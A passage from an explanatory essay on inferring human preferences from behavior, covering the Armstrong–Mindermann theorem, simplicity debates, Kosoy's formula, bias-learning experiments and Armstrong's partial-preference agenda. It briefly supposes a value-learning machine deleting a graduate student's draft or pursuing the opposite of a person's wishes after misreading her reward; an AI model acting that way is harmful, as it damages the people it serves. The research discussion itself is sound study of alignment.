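Kokotajlo then responded to the paper's three arguments for the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that human judgments about irrationality are very complicated. He replied that the policy is complicated too, since a huge and messy neural network produces it, so the sensible pair could be both very complex and the simplest option. They had argued that the sensible pair contains information that is not in the policy. He replied that the same is true of every way of generating a policy, because many programs generate the same policy and identifying one of them gives more information than identifying the policy. They had also pointed to the long failure to derive preferences from behavior. He replied that physicists have not finished their work either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

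Kokotajlo's reply to the information argument is his least secure. It shows that extra information need not make a program longer, but Armstrong and Mindermann meant a specific kind of extra information, a judgment about which acts are mistakes. Kokotajlo did not claim his hypothesis was true. He suspected that the simplest account of a person would have many parts, not just a planner and a reward, and that people would have to debate which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

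He did offer a case where simplicity seems to work. A man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives inefficiently, and gives where others can see. One explanation is that he does care and has a separate excuse for each of these facts. Another is that he wants people to think he cares. Many people would accept the second explanation because it is simpler. But both explanations assume that the man acts more or less sensibly on his wishes, so the example shows that simplicity can help us choose among sensible explanations after someone has excluded the others.

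### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo also thought the paper's argument proved too much. The laws of a physical theory turn its initial conditions into everything that happens afterwards, much as a planner turns a reward function into a policy. Physics has degenerate pairs too. The universe could have begun as an empty void, with a law that lists every event in history. Or the initial conditions could be the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Both theories are only slightly longer than the simplest one. If such pairs discredit Occam's razor for preferences, he argued, they should discredit it for physics as well.

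Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run. The equivalent task in studying a person is to work out her policy, and simplicity can help with that. Splitting the policy into preferences and mistakes is a further task. He said a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could finish the job, but someone studying preferences with the same resources would still have to decide what counts as a mistake.

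A reader of the exchange made a similar point, arguing that predicting behavior doesn't require separating a planner from a reward function. The reader thought the split mattered only for questions about what would happen if one part changed, and would have been astonished to find that people have a reward in their heads that drives what they do. Kokotajlo agreed that prediction doesn't need the split, but he saw no argument that the shortest predictive program would lack it. He added that physicists also care about what would have happened. Asking whether posting nuclear launch codes online would have started a war, for example, requires laws that still apply when conditions change.

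Kokotajlo's parallel is close for the universe as a whole, since there is only one history to explain. But working physicists can drop a ball from many heights and see which rule stays the same. The walker has only one set of values, so no comparable experiment separates her planner from her reward function.

### Mistakes and the negated twin

Armstrong was not much worried about the three degenerate pairs themselves, since two bits of information would exclude them. But he expected other pairs, almost as degenerate, to take their place. Excluding those would need more information, and the process would end with someone writing out the sensible pair by hand.

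He argued mainly from the list of mistakes, which is trivial for a degenerate pair and detailed for the sensible one. He compared the pairs to two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file must be larger unless a short procedure can produce the detailed picture from the shared one.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* describes a small case in which six planner-reward pairs generate the same policy. Identifying the true pair requires extra information, about 2.6 bits if all six are equally likely. According to the post, further experiments on the person would not help, because a model in which she is fully rational will always be simpler than one that mixes biases and preferences. That claim relies on the 2018 paper's conclusion, so it cannot be used to defend that conclusion.

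Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong's comparison assumed what it had to prove. He argued that if the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, then the program for the policy already contains the information about mistakes, and there is little to add. Armstrong conceded that a short procedure might derive the mistakes from the policy, but he thought Kokotajlo had to support this claim, and he took the fact that nobody had found such a procedure as evidence against it. The exchange narrowed the dispute about Conjecture 9 to whether a short program could work out a person's mistakes from her behavior, which they left unanswered.

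Armstrong's remaining point was that even if Kokotajlo were right about everything else, simplicity could not distinguish the sensible pair of planner and reward function from its twin, in which both are negated. Kokotajlo replied that any theory in any field has a twin with two canceling changes, and that Occam's razor works well in other fields. In most fields the twin does no harm, just as it makes no practical difference whether invisible angels push the particles. But a machine that serves a person keeps the reward function and discards the planner. If it has inferred the negated pair, only one of the two minus signs remains, and the machine pursues the opposite of what she wants.

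Under the sufficiency hypothesis, the sensible pair of planner and reward function would keep a small, fixed advantage in probability over the same pair with both signs reversed. If the two minus signs take four extra bits to describe, the odds favor the sensible pair by 16 to 1. That leaves a 6 percent chance of getting someone's values exactly backwards, which is a serious risk in a large decision.

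### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. This seems to favor the greedy pair unfairly, because its planner checks the reward of every action, and each check runs the walker's whole policy. If she has eight options at a street corner, the program runs her policy eight times when once would be enough. Kokotajlo thought a measure that counted running time would suit a finite mind better. He pointed out that a short program could in principle simulate an entire universe until someone in it wrote down his policy, then copy it.

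In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann considered two such measures. Both add the length of the planner's program, the length of the reward function's program, and a penalty for t, the time the two take to produce the policy:

Kt = length(planner) + length(reward) + log t

KT = length(planner) + length(reward) + t

Neither measure penalizes the indifferent pair, because its planner never uses the reward and so runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair does incur a penalty for its repeated checks, although under Kt eight times the work adds only three bits if the logarithm is to base 2.

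Armstrong and Mindermann removed most of this overhead by letting the planner read the reward function's program as well as query it. The planner checks whether the program has the form "run this policy and give 1 for a match." If so, it runs the policy once and copies the result. Otherwise it compares the options as usual. It makes the same choices as before, and the pair is only slightly longer and slower than the policy. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair.

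The appendix also covers some simpler repairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is a short loop. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still combine them, for example by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann complained that most such suggestions came from a wish to avoid their result, not from any principle about planners and rewards.

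The appendix only sketches its proofs that the degenerate pairs stay close to the simplest when running time counts. It does not show that the sensible pair is far from the simplest. Kokotajlo's objection therefore also applies to these measures, and he said so when Armstrong cited the appendix.

### Scoring how well a person serves a goal

Some researchers have kept the preference for simplicity but changed what it applies to. As *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes, Orseau and colleagues (2018) put a simplicity prior on goals only and fixed the planner in advance. They assumed that an agent usually takes the best action and sometimes takes a random one, and used this model to estimate whether a system is an agent or just a device. Fixing the planner excludes the indifferent pair, the anti-greedy pair and the negated twin. But the model treats mistakes as random, so the walker's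 daily doughnut would still look like a preference.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has a more ambitious proposal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she acknowledged that any policy is optimal for a goal that rewards following exactly that policy. She also noted that Armstrong and Mindermann had used this kind of reasoning to argue that behavior alone cannot reveal goals, and said that she argues the opposite. Her formula appears in *PreDCA*, an explainer on her plan for an AI that would identify its user, infer what the user wants and help to achieve it. In simplified notation, the probability that a person with policy π has the utility function U is

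P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

U(π) measures how well the policy π performs according to U, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. The denominator is the probability that a randomly drawn policy π′ does at least as well as the person. A goal therefore scores highly if it is simple and few random policies would achieve it as well as the person does. The formula has no term for the planner, so it represents each pair by its reward function alone.

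| Reward function | Length of its description | Random policies that do at least as well as she does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | A few bits | All of them | Not far below 1 |
| 1 for whatever she does | About K(π) | Only exact copies of hers | Depends on how the random policies are drawn |
| −1 for whatever she does | About K(π) | All of them | About 2^(−K(π)), close to zero |
| Sensible reward R | K(R) | Few, if she usually serves R | 2^(−K(R)) divided by a small number |
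| Negated twin, −R | About K(R) | Nearly all, if she usually serves R | About 2^(−K(R)) |

The formula easily excludes the anti-greedy pair and can exclude the negated twin. Suppose the walker has ten equally important choices between a café and a doughnut shop and picks the café in eight. If she prefers cafés, 56 of the 1,024 possible policies do at least as well as hers. If she prefers doughnuts, 1,013 do. The two preferences are about equally simple, so the formula gives odds of about 18 to 1 that she prefers cafés.

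The reward for doing whatever she does is harder to exclude. If every policy is equally likely to be drawn, only one in 1,024 matches hers, so this reward has an advantage of 56 to 1 over a preference for cafés, before accounting for its longer description. With 1,000 choices and 200 doughnuts, the advantage is over 700 bits. If a simple rule explains when she buys doughnuts, describing it should take far fewer bits, and the copying reward still has the advantage. Readers of *PreDCA* noticed this problem and suggested making simple policies more likely to be drawn.

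With that change, the chance of drawing an exact copy of her policy is about 2^(−K(π)). This cancels the 2^(−K(π)) in the numerator, so the copying reward scores about the same as the zero reward. But the sensible reward R can now outscore them only by a fixed factor, however well she serves it. A program only slightly longer than R can store R, try every policy in a known environment and keep the best. That policy serves R at least as well as hers does, so the chance of drawing one at least as good as hers cannot be much below 2^(−K(R)).

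Kosoy had recognized the problem that a short program can describe a perfect optimizer. She proposed measuring a policy's complexity by its computing time and memory as well as its length, so that searching through many possibilities adds about as much complexity as writing the answer down. She later concluded that a version that ignores time and memory could also work if the agent's beliefs about the world come from a prior that no program can compute. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still raises the possibility that some highly goal-directed programs would get low scores because explicit optimizers are so simple.

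She also conjectured that if an agent is capable enough, its policy determines its goal closely enough for another agent to act on that goal. She later came to think her formal statement of this was false, though another version might hold. For less capable agents such as people, she expected some ambiguity to remain, and thought one could probably resolve it arbitrarily or by avoiding risk.

The formula can do more than the 2018 theorem seems to allow because it adds the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since no observation of the walker could confirm it. The direction of one inequality sign encodes the assumption. An early version of *PreDCA* had the sign reversed and gave low scores to the goals an agent served well, until a reader pointed out the error.

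The assumption is reasonable for most people in most situations, and much weaker than perfect or noisy rationality. But it fails when people choose wrongly more often than not. If the walker wants to eat at the café but buys doughnuts in eight of her ten choices, the formula favors doughnuts by the same 18 to 1. The formula can also favor a crude version of the right goal. A reader of *PreDCA* compared a goal of producing certain chemical states in people's brains with a richer idea of happiness that keeping brains in vats would not satisfy. An average person's behavior might serve both about equally well, and the formula would then favor the chemical goal because it is simpler.

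## Learning people's biases from data

Kosoy's formula scores goals without modeling how a person plans. Evans and colleagues modeled planning, but only with biases they had listed in advance. A third approach is to learn the planner from examples of behavior. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cited a draft, called it "a promising first try."

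Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A machine that assumed noisy rationality could not determine whether she underestimated the work. One that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and could then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

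### Two ways around the theorem

The planner in this experiment takes a description of the environment and a reward function, and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it, since a planner that ignores the reward can fit any behavior. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they penalized complicated planners. For the walker, this means she is equally impatient on every street, so what she does on one is evidence about how she plans on the others.

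This assumption does not rule out the negated twin, whose planner also stays the same from street to street. Shah and colleagues tried two different assumptions to solve this problem.

One algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal, a looser version of noisy rationality based on the everyday view that people usually act reasonably given their goals. It trains a planner to copy a perfect agent in simulated worlds, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they reproduce the person's behavior. Because the planner starts out seeking reward, the search should end near a sensible account of the person, rather than one that reverses the rewards and has her acting against them. If she is far from optimal, the search starts in the wrong place, and her behavior alone does not reveal this.

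The other algorithm assumes that the person's rewards are already known in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, keeps it fixed, and looks for rewards that would make the same planner produce her behavior in the remaining tasks. For example, suppose the algorithm is given what the café, the doughnut and the illness are worth to the walker. It can learn from her lapses that she is impatient, and then allow for her impatience when inferring her rewards on a street with a bakery and a noodle shop.

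Both algorithms need a planner that a computer can adjust in small steps, so Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network. Value iteration, a standard planning method, scores each location by the best total of immediate reward and the value of the next location, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The network follows the same steps, but training can change them, so it can learn to plan impatiently or misjudge risks. To infer a reward, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's output matches the observed policy.

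### The gridworld experiment

Shah and colleagues simulated people on random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. A move could fail and send the agent sideways. They used an optimal agent and five biased ones:

- the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters from Evans and colleagues
- a myopic agent that saw only nearby rewards
- an overconfident agent that thought the likeliest outcome of a move was even likelier than it was
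- an underconfident agent that made the opposite mistake

Each of the six agents also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve. The algorithms received 8,000 policies from each agent. The algorithm that used known rewards learned the planner from 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the reward it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

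| Method | Average of all twelve agents | Optimal agent | Naive agent | Naive agent with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Learn the planner with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
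| Use an exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

On average, both learning methods did better than either fixed assumption. But when Shah and colleagues removed the optimal planner as a starting point, the inferred rewards became nearly worthless, even though this version was the best at predicting behavior. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. The theorem would lead one to expect this result, which bears out Christiano's worry that training for accurate prediction does not reveal what a person wants.

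Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. They concluded that the neural network's imprecision lost far more reward than learning the biases gained, because an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward from the optimal agent and the network only about 87 percent. But in their own figures, the gain and the loss are similar. Learning from known rewards gained about 10 percentage points on average over assuming noisy rationality, and the network lost about 11. The exact planner was also unreliable with agents that made random errors, as real people do. It recovered 92 percent of the reward from one noisy agent but less than 10 percent from two others.

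The gridworld also favored methods that ignore bias. Shah and colleagues suspected that assuming optimality often worked because the agent eventually reached its best square, which was enough to identify that square as the best. The walker's bias, by contrast, takes her to the wrong shop, so her destination is misleading. The near-optimal starting point helped partly because most of the simulated agents were close to optimal. Shah and colleagues recommended that, for the foreseeable future, researchers build in the biases they know about and learn the rest.

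### When a bias helps the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, removed the neural network and asked how much an observer could learn if he had an exact model of the bias. They started from the update that value iteration repeats:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of bias by changing one part of this formula at a time. Replacing the maximum with a noisy average makes the agent noisily rational. Changing the transition probabilities P makes it optimistic, or makes it overestimate its control over chance. Changing the reward r can make it weigh losses more heavily than gains, and lowering the discount factor γ makes it myopic.

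They then measured how much a policy reveals about a reward. If θ stands for the reward and d for the planner, the information is

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

where H measures the observer's uncertainty before and after he sees the policy. If every reward leads to the same behavior, the information is zero.

A perfectly rational driver's behavior can reveal almost nothing about her reward. In one simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. The rewards differed partly in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. The observer's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability he gave the true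 reward) was 1.383 for the farsighted driver and 0.690 for the myopic one, compared with 1.386 for guessing. He therefore learned almost nothing from the farsighted driver, but could narrow the myopic driver's four possible rewards to about two.

The walker shows the same effect. Suppose an observer knows how she discounts, and knows that the doughnut is worth +10 and the illness −9, but not what the café is worth. She sets off for the café, so its value divided by 3 must be more than 2, and the café is worth more than 6. She then gives in at the shop door and buys the doughnut, so the café's value divided by 2 must be less than 5.5, and the café is worth less than 11. A patient person who valued the doughnut and the illness the same way would eat at the café, and the observer would learn only that it is worth more than 1.

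Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems rational behavior carries no information about the reward, while noisily rational behavior identifies it exactly. Given two options, a rational person always takes the better one, however small the difference. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time if the gap in value is 1 and 95 percent if the gap is 3, so her error rate reveals the size of the gap. In simulations on 20 random problems, seven of the eight biases made inference better than rational behavior did at some strength and with enough data, but many other strengths made it worse.

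These gains require the right model. When Chan and colleagues assumed noisy rationality for agents with other biases, the damage was much larger than the differences among the biases. The observer could even do worse than if he had kept his initial beliefs. In the walker's case, an observer who starts with even odds on cafés and doughnuts has a loss of 0.69, but if he assumes noisy rationality, ten doughnuts raise it to 10.

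Approximate models did much better. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Treating one form of myopia as another also worked. This suggests that Shah and colleagues were right to recommend building in known biases, although every agent in these tests was simulated.

### How wrong the model can be

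No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved one pessimistic and one optimistic result about this.

The pessimistic result covers problems with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible error.

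In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. Suppose people with one extreme reward are also strongly attracted to a tiny interval around the number she picked. If the interval is narrow enough, the standard model still describes these people almost perfectly. But her pick is overwhelming evidence for the extreme reward, and an observer who uses the standard model misses it. Hong and colleagues thought this was unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to see.

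Their optimistic result is a bound on the expected error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward θ̃ and the true reward θ*. On the right, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model π̃ is from the person's actual behavior π* at her true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The constant c comes from a condition on how behavior responds to rewards. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

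Hong and colleagues gave a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, and so does a sophisticated version of the walker, who foresees her temptation. Suppose she can avoid the doughnut shop by taking a longer street, which reaches the café in three steps instead of two. If a doughnut is worth less than 9 when she eats it, she can resist it, so she takes the short street. If it is worth between 9 and 10.5, she could not resist it but would rather have the café, so she takes the long street. If it is worth more than 10.5, she takes the short street to get the doughnut. As the doughnut's value rises, she goes from likely to take the short street to unlikely and back to likely.

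Hong and colleagues also tested ten real people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position from their play, using assumed models ranging from a nearly perfect player to this imitation. The closer the assumed model was to the imitation, the smaller the error.

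This is encouraging evidence that better models of people lead to better inferences, but it does not overcome the 2018 theorem. The bound depends on how well the model predicts a person's behavior given her true reward, which an observer cannot measure without knowing that reward. For instance, the negated planner, given the walker's true values, predicts the opposite of what she does, but only someone who already knew those values could tell. Hong and colleagues could measure the model's error because they knew where the landing pad was.

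### Later models and their training data

Work since 2025 has largely overcome the technical problem Shah and colleagues faced. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network to infer reward directly from behavior, without a planner, using examples in which the reward is known. On the 2019 gridworlds, it did at least as well as the earlier known-rewards algorithm with every simulated agent, and came close to the maximum.

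The method also worked on simulated robot arms. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and move it, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The method could also learn from demonstrators that always reached for the wrong place, as long as their errors were consistent enough to reverse.

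The method needs new demonstrators to behave like the ones in its training data. If they do, its inferences approach the best possible as the data grow, without it having to know what is wrong with a demonstrator. Even the best possible inference can be poor. If half the people in the training data with the walker's record loved cafés and half loved doughnuts, the method would assign her the average of their two rewards. The pick-and-place task also needed many examples. With 80 training tasks and 100 labeled observations in each, the robot covered only 2 percent of the distance.

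Other researchers take the reward as given and infer only the bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modeled drivers who cannot pay attention to everything. Their simulated driver chooses which objects to keep in mind by weighing a better plan against the effort of tracking more objects, and may also have a habit such as ignoring ice. The researchers estimated a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars from the driving of 1,000 simulated agents. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that agents paid attention to parked cars despite the habit. The most harmful habits may therefore be the hardest to detect from behavior. The researchers also used recorded traffic scenes, but the drivers in them were still artificial.

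A fitted model can also show biases that are not there. To study how people learn from rewards, researchers often fit a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and interpret a higher rate for good surprises as a positivity bias. *Bias or Optimality* (2025) fitted such a model to simulated choices by an agent that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the usual standard of rational learning. The fitted model still showed the positivity and confirmation biases that researchers commonly report in people. A learned planner with the same flaw could correct for mistakes that people did not make.

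The assumption that a person always plans in the same way is also in doubt. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on learning human errors, including work by Evans and colleagues, treats the person's policy as fixed over time. Under that assumption, a newcomer to the walker's street who tries the doughnut shop once to see what it is like would look the same as a regular who gives in to temptation.

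### Who supplies the known rewards

Learning from known rewards gave the best average result in the 2019 experiment, and *Supervised Reward Inference* depends on them entirely. Both took the rewards from a simulator, and *Supervised Reward Inference* calls estimating them by other means an important open problem. Chan and colleagues had also used simulations, explaining that experimenters who asked people for pairs of behaviors and rewards would have to trust their own assumptions about which biases affected the answers. If those assumptions were wrong, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences."

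In studies of real people, the usual solution is for the experimenter to set the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* lists several earlier studies that did this, and one that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles. That assumption is safe enough for driving, but the equivalent in the lunch example would be assuming which shop the walker wanted to go to.

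Paying people is a more general method, but researchers still have to assume that the payment is what people care about. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), 110 people made 100 choices each for £0.75, and earning more points raised their chance of a £0.50 bonus. The task took 4.6 minutes on average. Someone who mainly wanted to finish quickly would choose carelessly, and a model based on the assumption that she wanted points would classify her choices as mistakes.

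The same problem could affect medical research. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) compared people with depression to a control group. Researchers asked participants to tell apart cartoon faces with slightly longer or shorter mouths and to maximize their total rewards. The model estimated how often each group was engaged in the task. But a patient who learns poorly from rewards and a patient who cares little about them could leave similar records. Because participants were instructed to maximize rewards, the model treats the difference as a matter of planning.

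Payment may also matter less than experimenters suppose. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyzed experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample had come from. The 90 people paid for good answers achieved 93.5 percent of the best possible result, and the 132 unpaid people achieved 92.3 percent, which was not a significant difference. Perhaps the unpaid group wanted to be right. If so, the experimenters' reward was not what drove people's choices, although both motives led to the same answers in this task.

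Known rewards are therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since whoever supplies them decides what counts as a mistake. The 2018 theorem does not apply once someone has supplied the correct rewards, but behavior alone cannot show that those rewards are correct.

Even if the rewards in a laboratory task are known correctly, they help only if people plan the same way elsewhere. Shah and colleagues considered this reasonable for variations on one task, but they expected people to have different biases in different tasks. Suppose the walker plays a game for points and waits whenever waiting earns more. An algorithm that learned her planner from the game would model her as patient. If it then observed her buying ten doughnuts, it would infer, as the noisy-rationality model did, that she prefers doughnuts to the café.

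## Writing the missing assumptions down

Learning a person's biases from examples still requires someone to say what the person wanted in those examples. Armstrong proposed supplying the missing information another way, by stating outright what counts as a preference and then looking for preferences in the person's thoughts.

### Alice's two reasons to call

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have. But he has been playing very confidently, as if he had them. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

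One explanation is that Alice wants money. She works out from the cards that she will almost certainly win, so she calls. The other is that she wants Bob and would like to flatter him by letting him win. She judges from his confidence that he has the better hand, so she calls in order to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Her call looks the same either way, but someone who could read her program could tell which version she was.

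This works only if the names in the program mean what they seem to mean. A computer runs a program the same way whatever its variables are called. If the number labeled "chance of winning" in the second program were really her chance of losing, that program would also have the goal of winning money. The problem of connecting internal symbols to the things they stand for is called symbol grounding. This problem is harder with a person, because nobody has labeled the patterns of activity in her brain.

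Watching Alice play other hands would help in practice. If she folded after learning that Bob had the tens, most people would conclude that she wanted the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agreed, but pointed out that anyone who reasons this way about a person already makes many normative assumptions.

### Partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for writing such assumptions down. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the definitions and the method of combining preferences, and the AI does most of the inference. Armstrong thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that this approach could lead to a safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

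The basic unit of the agenda is the partial preference. A person has a partial preference when she imagines two situations that differ in one respect and finds one better. Examples are "I wish I were rich rather than poor" and the walker's thought that she would rather not feel ill this afternoon. Armstrong calls the strength of a partial preference its weight.

Armstrong stated that this definition is a normative assumption and that nothing in the world forces anyone to adopt it. The definition avoids the theorem because two people can behave identically and still have different thoughts, as the two versions of Alice do.

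At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so Armstrong also counted the ones she would make if someone asked her a short question. He wanted the questions short because a long conversation can create new preferences. He also gave less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's ordinary concepts may not apply.

To ground the symbols, Armstrong proposed testing how well a pattern in the brain predicts something in the world. If an observer can reliably predict from a certain pattern in the walker's brain whether she is near the café, the pattern probably stands for the café. He warned that this test is open to abuse, because an observer who allows complicated enough patterns can find one that matches almost anything.

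### Combining preferences into a utility function

The next step turns these comparisons into a utility function, which scores whole states or histories of the world. People's actual preferences contain gaps and contradictions, so they do not form a utility function. Armstrong chose a utility function mainly because he expected it to be stable. An AI with inconsistent goals might change them over time in unpredictable ways, so he thought it safer to resolve the inconsistencies at the start.

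*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the calculation for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. For a red cube, the robot prefers the right bin to the wrong bin with a weight of 20, the right bin to the floor with a weight of 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with a weight of 12. These preferences conflict slightly, because the two weights of 12 add up to 24, not 20.

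The calculation finds the values that come closest to satisfying all three answers. The post's results match a rule that chooses utilities to minimize

Σ w × (gap − w)²

w is the weight of an answer, and the gap is the difference in utility between the two outcomes the answer compares. Suppose a cube is worth 0 on the floor, v in the right bin and −v in the wrong one. The sum is 20(2v − 20)² + 12(v − 12)² + 12(v − 12)², which is smallest when v is about 10.46. The robot cares a little less about blue eggs, so each weight is 3 lower for them and v is about 8.60.

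Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, change the weights of other preferences. The robot had some weak preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, and they produced strange results. The procedure rated an egg at one end of the belt above an egg on the floor, although the robot disliked every step an egg took along the belt. The robot had never compared eggs on the belt with eggs elsewhere, so the procedure had given the two groups the same average by default. The robot also had a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This lowered the weights of the belt preferences by 2, and because those weights were only 2 and 1, the preferences disappeared.

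Armstrong designed the procedure so that each meta-preference applies only to preferences below it in an order, which prevents loops. Meta-preferences about the procedure itself, such as a wish to give simple principles extra weight, are at the top.

The robot example is a calculation, not an experiment. Armstrong had looked for a real machine learning system with overlapping and contradictory models but found none that was transparent enough, so he made up the robot's answers and assumed that machine learning would group similar answers together correctly. The example checks that the steps fit together but skips the hardest ones, finding the preferences inside a brain and working out what they refer to. Armstrong wrote in the agenda that its ideas still had to be turned into rigorous mathematics, then code, and then experiments.

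### "I wish I did not want doughnuts"

The walker has two partial preferences about lunch. She would rather taste a doughnut than wait for the café, and she would rather feel well afterwards than ill. Suppose their weights match the discounted values she puts on each outcome. At the shop door, the doughnut is better than the café meal by 10 − 9/2 = 5.5, and avoiding the illness is worth 9/2 = 4.5. At the start of the walk, these weights are 10/2 − 9/3 = 2 and 9/3 = 3. When two preferences conflict over a choice, the rule above favors the stronger one by the difference between their weights.

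Her wish not to want doughnuts is a meta-preference. It lowers the weight of her craving but leaves her dislike of feeling ill unchanged. The table shows the result if the wish has a weight of 2.

| When someone asks her | Craving | Dislike of feeling ill | Result without the wish | Result with the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the walk | 2 | 3 | Café ahead by 1 | Café ahead by 3 |
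| At the shop door | 5.5 | 4.5 | Doughnut ahead by 1 | Café ahead by 1 |
| Average of the two | 3.75 | 3.75 | Tie | Café ahead by 2 |

Without the wish, the answer depends on when someone asks. Armstrong defined the utility function for a person at one moment, and suggested averaging over a period to smooth out changes. A short period gives too much influence to passing urges, and a long one leaves more room for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them. For the walker, an equal average of the two moments gives an exact tie, so even a very weak wish would break it.

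The weight of the wish depends on how strongly she holds it. Armstrong did not want higher-level preferences to win automatically, and a vague wish should not override a deep love for someone. The weight also depends on how the procedure handles uncertainty. In the robot example, one optional rule reduces each weight by the standard deviation of the robot's answers to differently worded questions. If the walker's wish averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, this rule would reduce it to 0.5, and the doughnut would be ahead by 0.5 at the shop door. If she has no view about whether to use such a rule, the designer's choice determines what she is taken to want.

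The procedure also corrects for false beliefs. If she craves doughnuts partly because she mistakenly thinks they will keep her cheerful all afternoon, the procedure should keep her preference for being cheerful and drop the part of the craving that comes from the false belief.

But the procedure does not settle whether the wish deserves to count. The doughnut lover who likes to think of herself as a sensible eater may also say she wishes she did not want doughnuts, and with the same weights the procedure would treat her as it treats the walker. It would treat her differently only if she also had a higher wish, such as to stop judging herself by what she eats. Armstrong assumes that a person's own views about her preferences are the right authority on them. If her views come from shame or from other people's expectations, the utility function will include those too. He accepted a similar consequence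 for morality, writing that the procedure would give a selfish or bigoted person a selfish or bigoted utility function.

### Preferences as a stance

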